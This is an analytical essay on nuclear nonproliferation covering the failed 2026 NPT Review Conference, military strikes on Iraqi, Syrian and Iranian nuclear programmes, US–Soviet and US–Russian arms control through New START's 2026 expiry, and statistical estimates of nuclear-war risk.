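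Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conference. After four weeks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward because he saw no consensus for it. A main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

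Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed from the draft an expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a new arms treaty. Observers disagree about why the talks failed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) considers the situation worse than in 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement, because this time several countries were ready to block it and the five recognized nuclear powers were divided. Viet's remark that more than one section of the draft was in difficulty supports Chatham House's view.

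Viet's description of a third failure as "disastrous for this regime" is probably too strong, because the inspectors' powers don't depend on these documents and no country acquired the bomb after the failures of 2015 or 2022. The state of inspection in Iran is more worrying. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade, and as AP reported in May, it had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. The treaty works mainly by providing information, so it is weakest when nobody can check where the most sensitive material is.

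The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the conference that some governments were "openly mulling" nuclear weapons. Part of this talk comes from American allies, although American protection was supposed to remove their need for such weapons. Polls in South Korea regularly find that around 70 per cent or more of people want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, told his parliament in March 2025 that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan ought to have nuclear weapons, and the government restated its policy against them. None of the three governments has announced a weapons programme, and Polish leaders are partly seeking a share in an ally's deterrent.

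### Cooperation or discipline

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the treaty began as collusion between the superpowers, each of which agreed to hold back its own allies. Gavin's archival work supports this. He describes Russians and Americans from the mid-1960s "working together to keep allies and ideological fellow travelers" from getting the bomb, despite their other disputes.

CSIS objects that the treaty has outlived the Cold War by decades. China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War ended, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. This is good evidence of the treaty's wide appeal but weaker evidence against the role of discipline. The United States was stronger relative to other countries in 1995 than in 1970 and still had its alliances, so the years since 1991 do not show how the treaty would fare without a dominant power behind it.

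In these cases, pressure from a superpower seems to have mattered most where the danger of spread was greatest. West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the Soviet Union's allies in eastern Europe had enemies close by, and several had the industry to build a bomb. All of them depended on a protector that opposed their having one. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their warheads under pressure from both Washington and Moscow. Argentina and Brazil are the only rivals here that restrained each other largely by themselves. Sweden and South Africa gave up their weapons programs mostly for their own reasons, and the many countries that never considered a bomb presumably had their own reasons too.

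The superpowers' control over the spread of nuclear weapons was incomplete. China defied both of them, France defied the United States, and Israel and Pakistan were able to acquire weapons because Washington decided that other goals mattered more. Cooperation from others also made control easier. Inspectors from a body that many governments trusted could accuse North Korea more credibly than the CIA could, and American sanctions would have achieved less if European exporters had kept selling.

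A world of many roughly equal powers could copy the inspections and the export rules, but it would not necessarily include a state able to make South Korea stop pursuing nuclear weapons. The behaviour of American allies over the next decade or two will test this judgement. If they stay without nuclear weapons while their trust in American protection declines, the treaty and their own preferences deserve more credit than this section gives them.

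## Military attacks on nuclear programmes

When inspections, sanctions and allies fail to stop a nuclear programme, a threatened state can still bomb it. The planners of 1946 expected states to do this together, once an international agency had warned them. No such agency exists, so states have decided for themselves which plants to attack and when.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen attacks between the 1940s and 2007 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way, including the Allied raids on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany and Iraq's raids in the 1980s on Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr.

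### Which programmes states choose to attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear plants of a state without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's case histories for those years include three programmes that were attacked (Germany's, Iraq's and Iran's) and at least six that a rival seriously considered attacking but did not (those of Israel, China, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea).

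Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three things made a state more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or to seriously consider it: past violent conflict between the two, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and clashing foreign policies. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict. The margin of error is wide, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

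The study also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Some of Fuhrmann's own cases seem to contradict this. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann gives fear of condemnation as one reason India never attacked the plant. American officials refrained from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because they feared the losses in a war that might follow. The mismatch may arise because the study groups attacks together with plans that were never carried out. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from carrying out a plan but not from drawing one up.

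The 16 known attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 had modest results. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme somewhat, but wartime attacks did less because the attackers missed or did not know where the important plants were. The most effective strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when strikes are hardest to justify in law.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs.

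The case for the raid on Osirak is that Iraq lost its most obvious source of plutonium and still had no bomb ten years later. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had diverted any. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, argues that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam increased the number of scientists and the funding tenfold, and that by 1987 Iraq was working on the weapon itself.

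The raid may not explain all of that growth, since Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb. No one can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. The change of method is easier to attribute to the raid. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in plants that it could hide, partly with the electromagnetic process the Americans had used at Oak Ridge. The French technicians and international inspectors who had been able to visit Osirak did not know about the new plants, and the apparent success of the raid gave outsiders less reason to look for them.

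On balance, the Iraqi evidence is more persuasive than Begin's claim. The raid probably set back a plutonium route that was unlikely to give Iraq a bomb, and left Iraq closer to a uranium bomb by 1991 than it would otherwise have been.

### Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2007

Iraq's secrecy after the Osirak attack made the next attack less effective. During the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites and badly damaged some, but many bombs missed, and the planners did not know that other sites existed. Rodman, in a blog post for an Israeli newspaper, credits the inspections and sanctions after the war with dismantling the programme. For a few years, the inspectors were something like a central authority for nuclear weapons in Iraq. They could go almost anywhere and destroy what they found, because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had made inspections a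 condition of the ceasefire.

Inspections in Iraq depended on continued force. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. In December 1998 American and British forces attacked Iraq again, but hit only one plant that mattered to the nuclear programme. The inspectors had left just before those strikes and did not return for nearly four years. Without inspectors in the country, American officials came to believe that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. After invading in 2003, the United States and its allies found that Iraq had not restarted it.

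Israel's raid on Syria is the best case for striking early. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building secretly with North Korean help and had not yet begun to operate. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request to bomb it because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. But Syria did not retaliate, and few leaders protested. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and no one has found evidence that it tried to build another reactor. Civil war began in 2011, and the Islamic State group later held the area, so it could have seized the reactor if Israel had left it standing.

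Iraq in 1981 and Syria each had one key nuclear plant, and neither was about to build a weapon. Fuhrmann warned that Iran would be a harder target because an attacker would have to destroy several sites.

### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. Most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, so uranium at 60 per cent has already had roughly 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90. Shafaq News, relaying Reuters, reports that the unaccounted-for uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

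On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. American and Israeli strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. The attacks also severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab and did some damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The agency's findings in June had changed very little since just before the war, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*.

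By early December 2026 the position was as follows.

- **Plants.** The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except the new one at Isfahan, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports. Iran says that attackers hit that plant too, but the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds any uranium.
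- **Uranium.** The agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran still has or where it is. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular traffic early in 2026. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, said in November that not "a single atom" would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).
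- **Inspection.** Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but no other site that year, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. At the end of November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).
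- **Treaty.** Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parliament has withdrawal bills ready and is waiting for the leadership to decide, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

The strikes therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, but they also left the outside world without most of its knowledge of the programme. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms before the bombing. By a rough calculation, a single set of about 170 advanced centrifuges could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in about a month, and a hall large enough to hold them is easy to hide. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon. It is unknown whether Iran has enough working centrifuges, partly because of the strikes and partly because it had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge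 workshops since 2021.

In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions (The Express Tribune (2026)). Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto any penalty in the Council. Baruch wanted to remove this kind of veto in 1946.

### Can force replace an authority?

Supporters of force can point out that Iraq, Syria and Iran have no nuclear weapons. These are the three countries whose nuclear programmes Israel or the United States attacked without a war already under way. The raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 also killed few people. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* notes that neither country retaliated, whereas Iran retaliated on a large scale. The war of 2026 has done far more harm. By November it was in its ninth month without a settlement. Large-scale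 fighting had mostly stopped, but the United States was blockading Iranian ports, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz remained disrupted, and oil prices had risen around the world.

Bombing delayed these programmes, and the value of the delay depended on later events. Iraq used the years after 1981 to build a larger programme, which ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the resulting war. Syria fell into civil war. Neither Israel nor the United States could have counted on these events.

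States also use force against only some nuclear programmes. Every target in Fuhrmann's list of attacks on states without nuclear weapons was undemocratic, and attackers did not strike friendly states. The United States tolerated Israel's bomb and, for most of the 1980s, Pakistan's programme. A central authority would be meant to stop any country's programme, but a strike requires an enemy able to carry it out and a target that cannot retaliate too severely.

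### What threatened states may learn

The other lesson people draw is that governments get attacked unless they have the bomb. Some Iranians now say so openly. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, has called for withdrawal from the treaty, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*. The lawmaker Kamran Ghazanfari argued that Iran should have a deterrent because fear of retaliation has kept nuclear-armed states from using their weapons on each other since the Second World War. Such statements are also a way to put pressure on Washington, and the leadership has not acted on them.

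Four countries usually carry the argument:

| Country | Nuclear position | What happened | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | No active programme by 2003 | The United States and its allies invaded and overthrew the government | The invaders believed it was hiding weapons |
| Libya | Gave up an unfinished programme in 2003 | NATO bombing in 2011 helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi | The cause was a civil war, and Libya might never have finished a bomb |
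| Iran | Uranium close to weapons grade, no known weapon | Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026 | Its nuclear work was itself a main reason for the attacks |
| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Nobody has attacked | It could already shell Seoul, and the United States held back in 1994 |

In 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to invade. But North Korea had tested its first bomb five years earlier, so Libya's fate can at most have strengthened its resolve to keep its weapons. Nuclear weapons do not fully protect a country from attack. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991, and the BESA Center says Iran targeted the site in its retaliation.

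Iran is the hardest of the four to interpret. A bomb might have deterred the attacks of 2025 and 2026, but a faster programme might have brought them on sooner. A government that wants nuclear protection is in the most danger while it is building the weapon, and Libya's leaders could reasonably have given up their programme to escape that danger. Syria fits the lesson badly, because it was attacked and apparently did not try again.

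This evidence doesn't settle whether attacks stop countries from getting the bomb. The three countries attacked in peacetime don't have one, but most weapons projects now fail anyway. In Hymans's figures, seven of the ten projects begun after 1970 did not succeed. At that rate, the chance that three programmes left alone would all fail is about a third (0.7³ = 34 per cent). The comparison is only rough because his ten projects include Iraq's, which was attacked. An Iranian nuclear test would reduce the strikes' record from three out of three to two out of three, and would make it look much more likely that attacks lead countries to want the bomb.

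## Arms races and arms control among the nuclear powers

Treaties, sanctions and air strikes have affected how many states own nuclear weapons, but the harm a nuclear war could do depends more on how many weapons those states hold. The two superpowers had more than 60,000 between them by the mid-1980s, so on that measure the record looks worse than the absence of nuclear war suggests.

### The size of the stockpile

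| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 | 40,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 | 64,000 |
| 2000 | 10,600 | 12,200 | 24,000 |
| January 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 9,745 |

The table counts warheads in military stockpiles, mostly in round numbers. The American totals up to 2000 come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The 2026 figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, which estimates them from official reports, visible forces and the fissile material each state has probably made. Its total is 12,187 when retired warheads awaiting dismantlement are included. NTI, a nuclear security organization in Washington,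 puts the matching total for the mid-1980s at about 70,000. The number of warheads in the world has fallen by about five-sixths, whether or not retired ones are counted.

The decline in the number of nuclear warheads has nearly stopped. Kristensen and Korda found about 130 more usable warheads in January 2026 than a year earlier, and the total fell only because Russia and the United States were still dismantling old ones. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

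### Why the superpowers built so many

Retaliation requires far fewer warheads. In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to 39 per cent but destroy hardly any more industry, because the best targets would already be gone. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that no nuclear-armed state apart from Russia and the United States sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons.

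But those 400 warheads have to survive a first strike and then reach their targets. A planner who expects half the force to survive and 80 per cent of the survivors to arrive needs 400 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8), or 1,000 warheads. A more cautious planner, who assumes that 20 per cent survive and 60 per cent of those arrive, needs more than 3,300. The rival cannot be sure that these 3,300 are only for retaliation, so it repeats the calculation against a larger threat.

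Both sides also aimed at each other's missiles, hoping to limit the damage if war came. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, a side needs two more warheads for each missile its enemy adds. In 1970 the United States began putting several separately aimed warheads on one missile, and the Soviet Union later did the same. A missile with ten warheads could threaten five silos, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first and made the fear of a first strike more reasonable.

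Mistaken intelligence added to the fear. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Khrushchev later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American intelligence estimate of February 1960 predicted 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, and the air force expected more. Kennedy campaigned for president on this supposed "missile gap". By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programmes, and he did not reverse the increase when the estimates fell.

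The armed services competed too. The air force wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, and McNamara settled on 1,000, partly because he doubted that Congress would accept fewer. The navy, which stood to grow if its view prevailed, argued that submarines were enough to deter an attack. The United States bought both the missiles and the submarines, and kept hundreds of bombers. In "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), the historian David Rosenberg describes how war planners set damage standards that increased the number of weapons they needed. By one naval estimate, the 1960 war plan called for 300 to 500 kilotons to cause the damage that one much smaller bomb had caused at Hiroshima.

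Exaggerated fears cannot explain all of the build-up. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American forecasts in the 1960s had often underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The American stockpile shrank after 1967, while the Soviet one grew nearly fivefold over the next two decades. Soviet leaders were partly catching up after their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, but they kept building long after they had caught up.

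### Limits without an enforcer

The first agreements after the Cuban crisis were modest. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between them, because messages during the crisis had taken hours to arrive. Kennedy also wanted to ban all nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), an American group that favours such treaties, the talks failed because the two sides disagreed on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned only explosions that each side could detect from a distance. Both superpowers carried out most of their tests after signing the treaty, and they did so underground, so it reduced fallout more than it slowed the arms race.

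The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles. A country that could shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived its first strike might be tempted to strike, and its rival would add warheads to get through. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It set no limit on warheads, and both sides fitted more of them to each missile. The world stockpile of nuclear warheads grew by roughly half between 1972 and 1986.

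Actual cuts began under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. At Reykjavik in 1986 they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defences, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers.

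The treaties deserve only part of the credit for the smaller stockpiles. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, before START took effect that December. Much of the cut was in short-range weapons, which no treaty covered. President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that he would withdraw most of them. Gorbachev replied with similar steps a week later, and neither asked for inspections. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and the war these weapons were meant for had become hard to imagine.

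### How each side checked the other

Verification relied on three methods, each covering what the others missed.

- **Satellites** could count silos, submarines and bombers. The 1972 agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding weapons from them. A satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, which is one reason SALT counted launchers.
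- **Data exchanges** told each side what it should expect to find. Under New START, the two governments exchanged full lists every six months and notified each other when weapons moved between bases or left service.
- **On-site inspections** tested those lists. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, including up to ten at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so that they could count the covered warheads.

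Suppose one side had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random each year. They would have had a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year, and an 88 per cent chance over two years. A country could have hidden a smaller violation more easily, but a few dozen extra warheads would not have protected it from retaliation.

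Both sides complied in large part because each could already destroy the other. Each could therefore accept a limit and still meet its military needs, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* explains. Limits also saved money and made the other side's future forces easier to predict, and each government knew that the other could respond to a large breach by building more weapons.

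Finding a treaty violation did not guarantee a remedy. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the breach until 1989, then admitted it and dismantled the radar. By then Gorbachev wanted better relations for other reasons.

### The treaties end

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences against states such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also disliked a ban that did not apply to China.

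New START weakened in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the American government thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but the government had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale breach. So Russia roughly observed the limits for three years without inspectors, although its warheads had become harder to count.

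New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally answered. After the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a better one, and his officials said it should cover China's growing forces and all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START had left out.

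### China and the problem of three

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. It also had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) says China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. The figure of 200 matches the Pentagon's estimate for 2020, but the Stockholm institute's own estimate for that year was 320, so the arsenal has probably doubled rather than tripled.

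American officials argue that a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense. China replies that the United States and Russia, which have 83 per cent of the usable warheads, should cut first. If Russia insists on as many weapons as the United States, and the United States insists on as many as Russia and China together, both demands can be met only if China has none. An agreement would therefore require at least one government to accept fewer weapons than a rival or a pair of rivals, which is easier for a government that believes a few hundred are enough.

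### What has replaced New START

No binding agreement had replaced New START by December 2026. In February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did, and the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks soon. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was still no dialogue six months after the treaty expired.

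On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement contained no limits or steps towards them (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. That may make talks slightly more likely, but the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that as far as he understood, China's position had not changed, and that there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

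Russia and the United States still notify each other before certain missile launches and run round-the-clock centres for exchanging urgent messages, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. These arrangements reduce the risk of a mistake but do not limit either country's arsenal.

The United States and Russia both have stored warheads that they could put back on missiles, and analysts in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* think each could add hundreds within a few years. Satellites would show new silos, but without inspections they would not reliably show extra warheads on existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns of a return to worst-case planning. The missile gap makes that fear reasonable, although both governments now have far better intelligence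 than in 1960.

### Talk of renewed testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit every nuclear explosion, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Even so, the five recognized nuclear powers have carried out no acknowledged tests since that year. North Korea conducted the last known nuclear test, in 2017.

In October 2025 Trump ordered preparations for nuclear testing, saying that other countries were doing it. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secret nuclear explosions and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Asia Times reports that China denied it and that the test-ban organization had detected nothing that matched the claim. The lack of a detection is weak evidence of innocence, because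 the organization's network was designed for explosions of about a kiloton, and a country can muffle a small one by setting it off in a large cavity. The United States has used conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to spot such tests (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023 and says it will test only if others do. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organization, fears a "domino effect" if any major power starts testing (Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*). The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, so it would probably learn less from new ones than China would.

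### How long the agreements lasted

| Agreement | What it limited | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests anywhere but underground | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and bombers | Never ratified, observed until the United States exceeded it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
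| START, 1991 | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | The same, at lower levels | Russia suspended it in 2023, expired in 2026 |

Whether a treaty was legally in force made surprisingly little difference. The two powers observed SALT II for years although it never took effect, and the moratorium on testing rests on a treaty that has not taken effect either. But Russia suspended New START, a ratified treaty with no clause allowing suspension, and the American government could do little more than protest and withhold its own data. The agreements lasted while both governments wanted them, and no one could hold either government to them once it changed its mind.

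Treaties still made some difference while they lasted. They gave each side information it could not have got alone, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably prevented a costly race between defences and warheads during a hostile period. That treaty is the best evidence here that enemies can restrain each other. The deepest cuts to arsenals came around the end of the Cold War, when the two sides had least reason to expect a fight, so they are weak evidence of whether Russia, China and the United States could agree to similar cuts now.

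## What can be inferred from eight decades without nuclear war

Most of the arms control treaties have lapsed, but nuclear war has not followed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so by 2026 rival nuclear-armed states had existed for 77 years without a nuclear war. One can estimate the annual probability of nuclear war from that figure alone, without considering crises, false alarms or treaties, but the estimate depends heavily on what one believed beforehand.

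### Three figures from the same 77 years

The safest calculation rules out only high risks. If the probability of nuclear war is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. At 10 per cent a year, that is about one in 3,000, so a risk that high is hardly credible. By convention, statisticians set the upper bound at the risk that would have given the record a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)⁷⁷ = 0.05 gives a bound of 3.8 per cent a year.

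Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a side effect, and warn doctors not to conclude from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. A common shortcut, the "rule of three" (explained in *Missing data as data*), divides three by the number of observations and gives 3.9 per cent here.

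The bound means that a higher annual risk would have made 77 years without nuclear war unlikely, not that the true risk has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3.8 per cent. An annual risk of 3 per cent would still have produced 77 years without nuclear war about one time in ten, and a risk of zero would have produced them every time. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, uses similar arithmetic to dismiss 7 per cent a year, the top of one published range, because it implies a 99 per cent chance of war within 70 years.

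A single estimate requires a *prior*, which is how plausible each value of *p* seemed before any years had passed. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century *rule of succession* assumes at the start that every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible. After *S* events in *T* trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is then (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2). With no wars in 77 years, that is 1/79, or about 1.3 per cent. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without.

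The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 100 per cent. Many statisticians prefer it because it gives the same answer whether one works with probabilities or odds. Using it is equivalent to adding an imaginary half a war and half a quiet year to the record, so the estimate is 0.5/78, or about 0.6 per cent.

The two estimates differ by a factor of two because the imaginary war is the only war in the calculation, so counting it as half a war halves the result. More years of data would narrow this ratio only if they included a war.

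Laplace's starting point is also hard to defend for this question. It implies an even chance of nuclear war in the first year and only a 1 in 78 chance of getting through all 77, which is more pessimistic than almost anyone was in 1949. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and that people should choose the probability for the first period from comparable cases or common sense. The next table does this by keeping one imaginary war and varying the number of imaginary quiet years.

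| Annual risk expected in 1949 | Estimate after 77 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.56% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% |

After eight decades without nuclear war, people who first put the annual risk at 50 per cent and at 5 per cent now nearly agree, but someone who started at 0.1 per cent has barely changed their estimate. The record therefore corrects extreme pessimism but is a poor test of optimism. For similar reasons, analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory class the failure of deterrence as a data-poor problem and think any assessment of it needs expert judgement.

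*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil 2022) shows that the forecast also depends on how the quiet period is divided into trials. If the last 77 years count as one trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of nuclear war in the next 77 years at one in three. If each year is a trial, the chance is about one in two. Each choice implies a different, unstated prior. The paper recommends a formula that does not depend on the unit: after *T* years without an event, the chance of another *t* years without one is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). This removes the arbitrary unit but keeps the imaginary war, and the risk for next year is again about 1.3 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil say the formula will be a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

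### From one year to a hundred

People often quote a risk of nuclear war without saying what period it covers. Annual risks look small, but they accumulate. If the annual probability stays at *p*, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

| Annual probability | Chance of 77 quiet years | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
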